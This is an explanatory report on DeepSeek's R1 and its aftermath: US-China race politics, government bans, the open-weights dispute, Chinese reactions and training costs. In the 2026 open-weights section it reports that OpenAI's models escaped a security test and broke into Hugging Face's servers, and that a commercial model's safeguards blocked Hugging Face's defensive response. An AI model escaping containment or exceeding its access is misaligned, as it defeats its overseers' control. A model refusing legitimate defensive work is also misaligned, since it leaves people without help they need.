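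Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced a bill on 29 January to separate the American and Chinese AI industries. It would have banned AI technology imports from China and exports to China, joint research with Chinese institutions, and American investment in Chinese AI. Critics pointed out that the import ban might make it a crime to download R1. Congress did not pass the bill.

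Vice President JD Vance focused on removing obstacles for American companies. At an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February, he told other governments that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI and that heavy regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military purposes and surveillance. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

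OpenAI made the same case in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. It cited R1 as a sign that the American lead was narrowing, and described DeepSeek as subsidised and controlled by the Chinese state. It asked the federal government to override state AI laws and to protect companies' freedom to train on copyrighted material, arguing that Chinese developers would use such material anyway. OpenAI had commercial reasons to want both regardless of R1. R1 was also weak support for the copyright request, because DeepSeek had taught it to reason mainly on problems with checkable answers, and nothing about the release suggested that American companies were short of text.

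The argument for racing depends on three claims: that China is close behind, that the leading country will gain power that others cannot win back, and that faster development will keep the United States ahead. R1 was good evidence that China was close behind, but it was no evidence about whether the leader would gain lasting power. It also cast some doubt on the claim that speed would preserve the US lead, because DeepSeek had needed only four months to approach a model that OpenAI had hurried to release first.

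The belief in a race was also older than R1. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended pursuing artificial general intelligence through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

### What the Sputnik comparison gets right

Sputnik and R1 both made a rival's ability obvious to people who had not been paying attention. Specialists knew in 1957 that the Soviet Union was working on a satellite, and AI specialists had known about DeepSeek since V3 or earlier. But anyone with the right radio could pick up Sputnik's signal, and anyone with a phone could use DeepSeek's app. Officials also had good reason to worry both times. The Soviet Union had designed Sputnik's rocket to carry a nuclear warhead as far as the United States, and DeepSeek had shown that American companies could not count on having reasoning models to themselves.

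In *DeepSeek: Making Sense of the Reaction—and Overreaction*, Michael Froman (2025), president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, wrote that many people used the phrase to mean a shock that should make Americans doubt their competitiveness and invest more. Others thought this was an overreaction, because DeepSeek might have used more computing power and money than it had admitted. Froman asked the institute's fellows about the question. He ended with a paragraph that called the challenge "not a zero-sum race but a test of systemic resilience", then disclosed that DeepSeek's chatbot had written it.

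The comparison with Sputnik misleads about who was ahead. The Soviet Union was the first to put a satellite in orbit, whereas DeepSeek matched a kind of model that OpenAI was already selling. Sputnik also came out of a secret military programme. DeepSeek, a laboratory owned by a hedge fund, published R1's weights and much of its method, so American engineers could study the model immediately, which they could not do with Sputnik's rocket.

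A race also needs a finishing line. The Americans and Soviets eventually settled on reaching the Moon as theirs, but nobody has agreed on what would count as winning at AI. Trump's 2026 statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", does not define it either.

Washington also responded differently in 1958. Congress created NASA and paid for science teaching and university study, and the Defense Department set up the research agency that later funded the forerunner of the internet. Most of the officials who invoked Sputnik in 2025 wanted to help private companies build faster, but the history could equally have supported a call for public research money. Sebastian Mallaby, one of Froman's fellows, had dinner with machine-learning scientists on the day of the crash and found them excited, because the academics among them had spent years without the money to test their ideas and hoped that DeepSeek's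 efficiency would let them compete again.

American fears after Sputnik also proved exaggerated. Politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960, but by the autumn of 1961 US intelligence had concluded that the United States was ahead. Americans could infer very little from one impressive launch about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, just as they could infer little from one impressive model about how many chips China had or how widely it could use AI. People who cite Sputnik as a reason for urgency should take that mistake into account, although it does not show that the alarm of 2025 was misplaced, and Chinese models did stay close to the American ones.

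### Keeping DeepSeek out

Governments could restrict DeepSeek much faster than they could win a race, since most restrictions only required an order to their own staff. Italy's data-protection authority went further on 30 January 2025 and ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italian users' data. The table lists the main steps, including those described in The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), Inside Global Tech (2025) and International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026).

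| Date | Who acted | What the restriction covers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Italy | DeepSeek's handling of Italian users' data |
| Early 2025 | Taiwan, Australia | Government agencies and devices |
| February 2025 | South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries | Access from government computers |
| Early 2025 | Texas, New York, Virginia and other US states | State-issued devices |
| 2025 | US Navy, Commerce Department | Government devices |
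| December 2025 | US Congress | National security systems |
| July 2026 | US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Civilian federal agencies, including tools that other companies built on DeepSeek's models |

The early bans mostly concerned the app. Federal and state governments worried, as they had about TikTok, that the company behind a popular Chinese app was collecting data about Americans and that Chinese law could oblige it to hand the data over. A Senate bill, S.765, also targeted the app and would require the executive branch to remove any "DeepSeek application" or successor from its systems.

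The most sweeping indictment came in April 2025 from the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, whose Republican chairman and senior Democrat released it together. In the House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), investigators made four claims:

- DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated as a Chinese military company.
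- It shapes its answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party, as Chinese law requires.
- It very probably built its model by unlawful distillation of American ones.
- It appears to run on Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that need a licence for export to China.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called DeepSeek "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal" in the committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). The committee wanted wider and better-enforced export controls, measures against Chinese models, and preparation for a "strategic surprise" in advanced AI.

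Some of the committee's claims are better supported than others. DeepSeek's own privacy policy supports the claim about data, and anyone can check the censorship by asking about the Tiananmen Square massacre. The committee's statement that DeepSeek manipulates more than 85% of its responses can only be true of questions on subjects such as Taiwan and human rights, because a model that distorted most of its mathematics and code would not have performed nearly as well as o1. The evidence for the claims about distillation and chips is still disputed. Even together, the four claims do not show that DeepSeek is a weapon. A Chinese company that stores data in China and censors its product is obeying Chinese law, which is a good reason for an American official not to use the product but weak evidence that the state directs the company.

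DHS treated DeepSeek as a data security risk in an order that Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed on 24 July 2026. In the order, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the department describes DeepSeek as privately owned. But it warns that Chinese intelligence agencies have wide powers to access private companies' infrastructure, so they could obtain whatever federal employees type into DeepSeek. Agencies had to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they had, although they could request exceptions for mission-critical work. According to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, the department made the order public only on 19 October, nearly three months after it took effect.

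The order goes further than the bans of 2025 because it includes products that other companies have built with DeepSeek's models. R1's release and the app's behaviour are not enough to justify that wider scope on security grounds. If a software company downloads R1 and runs it on servers in Ohio, no prompt travels to China, so the concern about data doesn't apply, although the model's political slant does come with the weights. DHS adds that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but the published finding it cites concerns DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate software.

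One defence of the wider ban is that nobody knows how to inspect billions of parameters for hidden behaviour, and an agency loses little by choosing another model. That is a sensible rule for government purchasing, but it would apply equally to any model from a developer the government distrusts, and DHS named only DeepSeek. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of the privacy risks in the order could also apply to other Chinese models and to American ones.

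American officials had meanwhile taken up the complaint about copying. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Bot Mutiny notes that DHS did not rely on this accusation in its order. If true, it is a reason to protect American models from DeepSeek, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek's models are safe for a federal agency to use.

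### The case against a race

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of neural networks, chaired the first International AI Safety Report, which came out on 29 January 2025, two days after the crash. Nearly a hundred experts contributed, with advisers from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. They surveyed the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI and made no policy recommendations. They finished writing before R1 appeared, but they warned that competition gives companies and governments a reason to neglect risk. Bengio told the *Guardian* that R1 meant a closer race, which was usually bad for safety. He reasoned that developers who feel far ahead have time to be careful, but will hurry if they see a rival catch up.

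An unnamed American AI executive told the House committee that people in the industry claimed an American lead of 18 months, but that "it's closer to three months". If a company needed four months to test a new model thoroughly, an 18-month lead would let it finish the tests and still release the model 14 months before its rival. With a three-month lead, the rival would release first by a month, and managers would feel strong pressure to shorten the tests.

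Alvin Graylin, a technology executive, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argued in *MIT Technology Review* on 21 January 2025 that nobody could win an AI arms race between the United States and China. Their essay appeared one day after R1's release and before technology stocks fell. They wanted the two governments to work together on safety and shared research, since accidents and misuse would harm both. A few days later, many readers took R1 as proof of their claim that trying to hold China back was futile. But the more important half of their argument was that China would accept an agreement and keep it, and a company's release of a model is not evidence of that.

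In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the evidence does not show China's government racing to build superintelligence. He thinks American technology companies and their allies have promoted the idea of a race because it helps them obtain light regulation, public support and controls on foreign competitors. OpenAI's submission to the White House fits this description closely. But a claim can be true even if a company profits from it, and people who reject the idea of a race have interests too. Huang, for example, wants to sell chips in China. Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about what China's government is trying to do is more useful than his point about motives, but a model from a privately funded laboratory is poor evidence either way.

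Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make the fullest recent case against racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They accept that AI far more capable than people may arrive within decades, and describe three ways racing towards it could end badly.

The United States could lose the race, since at most one side can win. The race could also start a war. Armies would automate more of their decisions, leaving people less time to think in a crisis, and each government might fear that the other was about to gain a permanent advantage. Officials can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no reliable way to measure an opponent's AI, so both sides might believe they would win. Taiwan adds to the danger because much of the world's advanced chipmaking is there. Both countries might also lose control of the AI they build. Developers reward an AI system for its behaviour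 without knowing what goals produce it, and governments in a race would have less time to find out.

Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety, on its own and with China, and to avoid provoking a race. Their own point about measurement makes any agreement to slow down difficult, because if the two governments cannot tell how capable each other's AI is, they will struggle to check whether the other is keeping its promise. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might help to monitor arms-control agreements, but that help would come too late for an agreement about whether to build advanced AI.

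The two governments have since begun to talk about AI while still competing. According to CNA's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*, Washington proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security, and Trump and President Xi Jinping, who met in September 2026, planned to discuss AI again in Shenzhen that November. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that when news of the DeepSeek ban broke between the two meetings, China's commerce ministry protested and in the same statement urged the United States to make full use of the new AI dialogue. The dispute has not ended the talks so far, but they concern incidents, a much smaller step than limiting how fast either country builds AI.

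### Whether a lead of months is worth having

Supporters and critics of racing both cited the four-month gap between o1 and R1. The critics argued that it showed no lead lasts, because rivals can repeat, copy or steal the leader's work. Michael Horowitz, another of the fellows whom Froman consulted, concluded that the advantages of moving first "for this generation of AI models may be limited". If that is right, a country that cuts corners on safety to get ahead takes on lasting risks for a lead of a few months.

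Amodei replies that a short lead is a reason to lengthen it. By July 2026, in *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wanted a ban on industrial-scale distillation as well as the chip controls he had long defended. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes his view that distillation cannot give China equal or better AI but can bring it "to within a few months of the US frontier". On this account, the critics are wrong to treat the short lead as inevitable, because a government could lengthen it by stopping distillation. The government would then have time to spend on safety, which Bengio also thinks a comfortable lead allows.

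The reply is strongest if, as Amodei had suggested, AI that helps build better AI can turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. If progress stays gradual, a three-month lead is a minor commercial advantage. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of a lasting lead seriously, which creates some tension in their argument. They warn that espionage might wipe out any lead, and that fear of a decisive lead might start a war. As they point out, both can be true if governments fear an advantage that would not last, but then the best remedy might be to convince governments of that.

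R1 cannot settle this because it showed one company following another with an approach already known to work, when the relevant training was still cheap. Nobody has yet seen a country try to follow a rival whose AI was doing its own research.

Another weakness in the case for a longer lead is that nothing obliges the leader to spend the extra months on safety. American companies compete with one another as well as with China, so OpenAI would hesitate to test for four months if Google or Anthropic were two months behind, however far behind DeepSeek was.

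### Publishing models as DeepSeek did

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in late January 2025 that R1 showed open models overtaking proprietary ones, not China overtaking the United States. He said DeepSeek had built on open research and open software such as PyTorch, a programming framework that began at Meta, and that everyone else could now build on the work DeepSeek had published.

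LeCun was right that DeepSeek owed a good deal to other companies' published work, but R1 had come near the best closed models without overtaking them. He also left out that DeepSeek had learned from a closed company that this kind of model was possible. R1 therefore shows how much a follower gains when others publish, but not whether the leader gains by publishing, which is what a company or government has to decide. LeCun's employer had already chosen to publish its models, so he was also defending its strategy.

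American companies moved some way towards his position. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Reddit users on 31 January 2025 that the company had been on the wrong side of history over open models, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed. OpenAI published two open-weight models that August. Taboga counts such releases among the American responses to R1. The White House also came to see open publishing as a way to compete. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading American open models, on the reasoning that other countries would build on whichever good ones were available.

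Kat Duffy, also at the Council on Foreign Relations, had made a similar point in the week of the crash. She argued that most countries want useful AI soon and care little about artificial general intelligence, and that cheap models that run on existing chips suit them better than the ever larger American ones.

Taboga offers a reason why some companies should favour free models even though they cannot sell them. When open-source software spread in the 1990s, profits moved from the software that had become free to what customers still had to pay for, such as infrastructure, support and distribution. Free models would likewise benefit companies that rent out computers or sell chips, but not those that mainly sell access to their own models.

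### The dispute over open models in 2026

The question became urgent again in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays reporting by Axios that American officials were considering pressure from regulators, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings to discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning the models outright. In 2025, the Commerce Department had looked into putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from dealing with them without a licence.

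On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They compared open models to open-source software, which now underlies most of the internet and much of the US military's computing, and asked Washington to deal with abuses through narrow rules. They also argued that the United States should lead in building open AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Andreessen's own firm were among the first to sign, so Andreessen, who gave the race its slogan, had put his firm's name to publishing models openly as the way to win it. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By early August, 235 companies had signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), but Anthropic had not.

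On 27 July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open models, and called them a public good so long as they lacked dangerous abilities. But he thought some future models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A company that runs a closed model can refuse such requests, watch for misuse and cut users off. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the refusals away on their own machines, and the company cannot recall the copies.

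The signatories answered that closed models are not inherently safe either, since outsiders can break into or misuse them, and that wide access helps defenders. An incident that month supported their argument. OpenAI's models had escaped from a security test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Hugging Face first turned to a commercial American model to help it respond, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

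The example is strong for computer security, where defenders and attackers need much the same knowledge and a defender can repair a flaw within days. Amodei's counterexample is biology. He argued that a capable model might soon help someone make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Both arguments could be right in their own fields, in which case the danger of publishing a model would depend on what it can do. Amodei draws roughly this conclusion and wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. But an American testing law could not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that had failed the test. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once its weights are out.

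DeepSeek openly released a model that was good at contest mathematics and programming, and no catastrophe followed. The people who feared R1's openness in 2025 could not point to harm it had done. That is reassuring about R1, but it gave the people who celebrated its openness almost no evidence about more dangerous models, such as one that could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

Amodei and the signatories agreed that a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models would be a poor tool. Amodei argued that only legitimate American companies would obey it, and they are unlikely to be the ones misusing a model. He said a ban would mainly protect companies such as his own from competition.

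By November 2026 American officials had still not imposed one. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in Hindustan Times, describes a plan to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, in the hope of embarrassing them into stopping. It would apply to companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. Airbnb replied that it uses few Chinese models and runs them only through approved providers in the United States, so that its data stays separate. Two House committee chairmen had also written to the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, which had both used versions of Moonshot's Kimi. Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen, welcomed the disclosure plan and said that a Chinese model carries risks even on American servers.

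Reuters had reported in September that a US government website was using a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to help people search proposed federal regulations. In October the three most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese.

China's government may limit the supply of open Chinese models before the US government does. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that observers had predicted since R1 that China would force its companies to close their models, but that open releases had continued. He thought the government had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In October 2026, China proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models.

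## How the release was read in China

Chinese officials drew two lessons from R1 within weeks of the release, one about self-reliance and one about sharing technology. Some Chinese engineers, investors and academics announced the end of American dominance, while others warned that the United States still led and that DeepSeek needed more chips.

### Liang Wenfeng among China's leaders

On 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, Premier Li Qiang asked experts and entrepreneurs in Beijing for comments on the government's draft annual work report, according to Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was among them. The government of Hangzhou, his home city, presented his attendance as a sign that homegrown innovation mattered more to the future of Chinese AI, in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable*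 (2025).

Officials must have invited him before they knew how the world would receive R1, so the invitation reflected DeepSeek's earlier work. Beijing knew the company for upsetting the domestic market before most people in Washington had heard of it. The Hangzhou account emphasises V2, the May 2024 model that started a price war among Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan (about $0.14) per million tokens, and Alibaba's cloud division responded by cutting some prices by as much as 97%, according to a Reuters story carried by DW (2025).

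Liang next appeared on 17 February, when President Xi Jinping met leading private entrepreneurs in this format for the first time since November 2018 (Caixin Global, 2025). He was not among the six executives who spoke, who included Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and the heads of the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree (Fortune, 2025). Analysts saw the meeting as a symbolic end to the government's crackdown on technology companies. The guests also included Jack Ma of Alibaba and the chairman of an animal-feed producer. Liang's presence is therefore better evidence of Xi's wish to reassure private business than of any particular view of R1.

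By February 2025, DeepSeek's rivals in the 2024 price war were adopting its models. Tencent, which had cut its prices in 2024, saw its shares rise that month when it announced that it would add DeepSeek's model to its messaging app, WeChat.

### Self-reliance and cooperation

Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave both official messages, self-reliance and international cooperation, in a single answer on 7 March 2025, recorded in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2025). CGTN, the state's international broadcaster, had asked him about DeepSeek and competition with the United States. Wang placed DeepSeek at the end of a line of achievements that began with China's atomic bombs, missiles and satellites. He said that "where there is blockade, there is breakthrough", and that American restrictions could not suppress innovation. He then said that technology should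 not be used to put up an iron curtain, and that China was ready to share the results of its innovation and wanted to help developing countries build their own scientific capacity.

The self-reliance message fits DeepSeek less well than it fits China's nuclear bomb. The government ran the nuclear and missile programmes, whereas a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek. DeepSeek also relied on foreign technology, including Nvidia's chips and the programming framework PyTorch. CGTN's *NPC spokesperson explains how China ensures data privacy, security* (2025) praised DeepSeek for "frugal innovation" and claimed that its software had got around the need for high-end hardware. But DeepSeek's H800s were close variants of Nvidia's best chip at the time.

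Officials had stressed cooperation earlier and more often. At a Foreign Ministry press conference on 10 February 2025, the *China Daily*, a state newspaper, asked about DeepSeek's new model. According to the ministry's transcript, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, declined to discuss the model but said that China favoured open-source AI, so that all countries could benefit, and opposed dividing technology along ideological lines. State outlets asked both this question and the one to Wang, which suggests that the ministry welcomed the chance to answer. On 4 March Lou Qinjian, spokesman for the National People's Congress, China's legislature, praised DeepSeek and said that innovation should not become "a game for wealthy countries and individuals".

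R1's open weights gave this message some substance, because a university in Kenya or Brazil could download the model for free. But DeepSeek itself had decided to publish them, and the message also served China's complaints about other governments. On 6 February, when South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek, Guo accused foreign governments of overstretching the idea of national security, according to Xinhua's *China to resolutely safeguard rights, interests of Chinese enterprises* (2025). His colleague Mao Ning said the same on 18 March about a ban in the US Commerce Department, as Zhou Jin (2025) reported in *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*. The release gave officials a famous example for a position they already held, since Guo had used the same phrase about new American chip rules at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' press conference on 14 January, six days before R1 came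 out.

Xi later committed himself to open source in a speech at China's World AI Conference. *Kimi and Xi*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, asked whether the promise would last. In October 2026, China proposed restricting exports of certain advanced models, which is a reason for doubt.

State-aligned commentators also differed in tone. Graphika, a company that tracks influence campaigns, found that state-linked and pro-China accounts were spreading the claim that R1's low cost and strong performance threatened American dominance of AI. *DeepSeek Insights Featured In New York Times, Reuters* describes what these accounts wrote but does not measure how many people they persuaded. On 12 February, by contrast, the *China Daily* published Zhou Shuchun's column *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor* (2025), which played down the comparison with Sputnik. Zhou had asked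 DeepSeek's chatbot for its opinion, much as Froman had at the Council on Foreign Relations, and it advised people to stay calm and not be "swayed by label-based narratives". The chatbot's advice is not evidence about the state of the competition, but the column shows that a state newspaper was willing to print a call for restraint.

The government also had a practical interest in R1. In March Chen Changsheng, deputy director of the research office of the State Council (China's cabinet), told reporters that China wanted to spread AI models through industries and households, drawing on its manufacturing and large market. A report of his remarks, carried by Renmin University of China, also mentions a rivalry between cities. Hangzhou was celebrating six start-ups, including DeepSeek, as its "six little dragons", and a speaker from Shenzhen replied that his city had "a bunch of dragons".

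### Engineers, investors and academics

DeepSeek was rarely mentioned even in China's AI community before December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: The View from China* (2025). On 26 January, the day before Nvidia's shares crashed, the investment firm Shixiang brought researchers and investors together in Beijing to discuss the company privately. Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* translates the notes, which are titled after their main conclusion, that vision matters more than technology. According to another translation, in The Low Down, the participants thought DeepSeek's chief aim was to advance intelligence, and that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, understood the technology far better than Sam Altman did. They also attributed DeepSeek's good reputation to its being the first to release working versions of methods such as o1's.

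These notes combine the views of unnamed people, most of whom had a professional stake in Chinese AI. But they met before American share prices fell, so the crash cannot have shaped what they said. They attributed DeepSeek's success to how Liang ran the company and what he wanted from it, and hardly at all to national strength. Liang had made a similar argument in July 2024, when he said that high costs and top-down management might make large technology companies badly suited to the future of AI.

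Li Guojie (2025), a senior Chinese computer scientist, argued in *Science and Technology Review* that DeepSeek had destroyed two superstitions: that AI could be developed only with enormous computing power and spending, and that whoever led in chip manufacturing would dominate AI. He also thought Chinese companies had gone from chasing others to rewriting the rules, which was an exaggeration because R1 followed a path that OpenAI had opened. Unlike people who thought computing power had stopped mattering, Li wrote that China would still need to increase its own "rationally" in the new period.

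On 24 February, a month after the crash, the general-interest magazine Xinmin Weekly (2025) printed both opinions in one article. It quoted a commentator, Guo Jin, who said that DeepSeek had moved the competition from computing power to data and algorithms and had broken an American attempt to monopolise AI. The magazine disagreed, arguing that even the best algorithm needs chips to run on. It noted that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had all just announced higher spending, with Alphabet planning $75 billion for 2025, a rise of 42%. It concluded with the rebound argument, that DeepSeek's efficiency was drawing companies into an even wilder race for computing. Huanqiu (2025), the Chinese-language site of the nationalist *Global Times*, claimed that R1 had ended the industry's dependence on piling up computing power, yet the same article called computing the foundation of Chinese AI.

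Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist and dean of public policy at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, warned against triumphalism. He called R1 a milestone but said the United States still led overall, and that "excessive nationalism" would harm China as the competition grew fiercer, according to Cai (2025), in *China is right to celebrate DeepSeek success but AI race isn't over*. He wanted looser regulation of AI and a national policy of supporting open source. He treats R1 as a reason to give companies more freedom, whereas Wang credits national effort in recounting the history of bombs and satellites.

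Other academics were more concerned about the effects of millions of people using the models. In China Securities Journal (2025), Qiu Zeqi of Peking University asked how China would obtain good data and protect intellectual property. Zhang Zheng of Tsinghua University warned in the same article of an "over-dependence" on AI that could go further than addiction to television or smartphones.

### What the studies of Weibo can show

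Two groups of researchers studied what ordinary users wrote on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Public attitudes toward DeepSeek on Chinese social media*, measured whether posts were favourable. The figures and method given here come from a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI. The researchers collected 86,008 posts, kept 59,679 after cleaning, and labelled 10,000 by hand for use with BERT, a language model that can be trained to sort text into categories. BERT matched the human labels 82% of the time and classed 46.3% of the posts as positive, 39.6% as neutral and 14.0% as negative.

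If BERT's error rate was the same throughout, it misclassified about 10,700 posts, more than the roughly 8,400 it labelled negative. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the finding that positive posts outnumbered negative ones is fairly safe. It would be wrong only if about 9,600 of the errors were negative posts labelled positive.

The sample cannot include posts that censors deleted or that users decided against posting. About 19,300 negative posts, or seven in ten of all negative posts, would have to be missing for them to have originally been as common as positive ones, which is a lot for a technology product. Deletion is also unlikely to have affected all criticism equally. *China's domestic debates under the shadow of geopolitics*, from the German China research institute MERICS, reports that Weibo suspended a user for seven days over a joke about women soldiers' make-up.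 Complaints about DeepSeek's overloaded servers were probably much safer to post than doubts about the government's account of its success. The figures are therefore better evidence of whether users liked the product than of whether they believed that account.

The sample has other biases. It counts posts rather than people, and companies and state media can post many times a day. One of the two peaks came on 19 March, when Weibo built DeepSeek into its own search assistant and so had a product to promote. The other came on 27 January, the day Nvidia's shares crashed, rather than on the day of R1's release, so attention in China seems to have followed attention abroad. Consistent with this, MERICS found that Chinese users took pride in a private company's success and that some were surprised by the foreign praise.

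Lin and colleagues also used software that finds groups of words that often occur together, and identified nine themes. The main ones included the transformation of industry, technological self-reliance and rivalry with the United States, whereas discussion of ChatGPT on Weibo and Twitter had centred on education, writing and productivity. Many Weibo users were therefore interested in DeepSeek partly because it was Chinese, though some worried about data security and dependence on foreign hardware.

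A 2025 study in the Chinese journal *Information Science* compared posts on Weibo and X that contained the word "DeepSeek". It grouped them with BERTopic, which puts posts with similar meanings together and identifies the words typical of each group, and then compared the groups using earlier research and expert opinion. The topics differed in five areas: technical progress, user experience, uses, government policy, and risks and ethics. These results show what people discussed but not what they thought of it. The paper presents them as a comparison of China and the United States, but people all over the world post on X, and a search for the English name misses posts that used only DeepSeek's Chinese name.

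### A shared premise and opposite policies

Wang Yi and the American critics of export controls agreed on how R1 came about. Wang's "breakthrough" under "blockade" restates the Brookings argument about scarcity in grander language. But Brookings wanted Washington to restrain the controls, while the Chinese version of the argument was a reason for China to build its own technology whatever Washington did. Li Guojie's essay ends with proposals for making Chinese AI self-reliant.

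Neither government acted as though scarcity were simply good for China. Guo said on 14 January that the American rules damaged China's interests, a complaint Beijing would have had little reason to make if it thought scarcity helped the country. But governments protest against most restrictions, so this is only weak evidence that scarcity harmed China.

Some commentators in both China and the United States also agreed that chips still mattered. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, wrote that DeepSeek had done something impressive with little computing power, but that a company with a lot of it could almost certainly do vastly more. Xinmin Weekly had made nearly the same point, and Liang later called computing China's biggest gap with the United States, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

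| Shared premise | Policy drawn from it in the United States | Policy drawn from it in China |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity made DeepSeek inventive | Restrain the controls and invest at home (Brookings) | Rely on Chinese technology, since sanctions cannot stop it (Wang Yi, Li Guojie) |
| More chips still mean better AI | Tighten the controls (Amodei, RAND) | Obtain or make more chips (Liang) |

Huang hoped to keep Chinese researchers on Nvidia's hardware, which required Washington to allow the sales and Beijing to accept dependence on Nvidia. The Chinese conclusions in both rows are a problem for that hope.

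## What R1 cost and whether it ran ahead of the trend

The $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of V3's final training run contributed greatly to both Li Guojie's claim that DeepSeek had destroyed a superstition about AI spending and the alarm of Nvidia's shareholders. Many people quoted this figure as the cost of R1, or of everything DeepSeek had done, and compared it with the budgets of whole American companies. Judging whether R1 ran ahead of the existing pace of progress requires comparable figures, some of which American companies keep secret.

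### The sum behind $5.6 million

DeepSeek estimated the cost of training V3 by multiplying the hours its H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* splits those hours into three stages.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
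| Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so the $2 an hour is a notional price. The choice of price makes little difference to the argument. The run would have cost $11 million at $4 an hour, and would have reached $100 million only at about $36 an hour. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted that outside estimates for V3 ranged from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Estimates that high must either include more than the final run or reject DeepSeek's count of the hours.

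Outsiders can check DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours for V3 against Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model with which Willison compared it. The computing needed to train on one token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses for it. Llama uses all 405 billion, while V3 uses 37 billion, about one-eleventh as many. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, and V3 took about one-eleventh of Llama's GPU-hours. DeepSeek's figure is therefore right only if its chips did about as much useful work per hour as Meta's, which is easy to believe. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less time to multiply than longer ones.

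Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used in AI, found it implausible that DeepSeek had underreported the cost. Amodei took the figure at face value, though he noted that outsiders can verify the model's size but not how many tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as many tokens, pretraining would have cost about twice as much, which is still only around $11 million.

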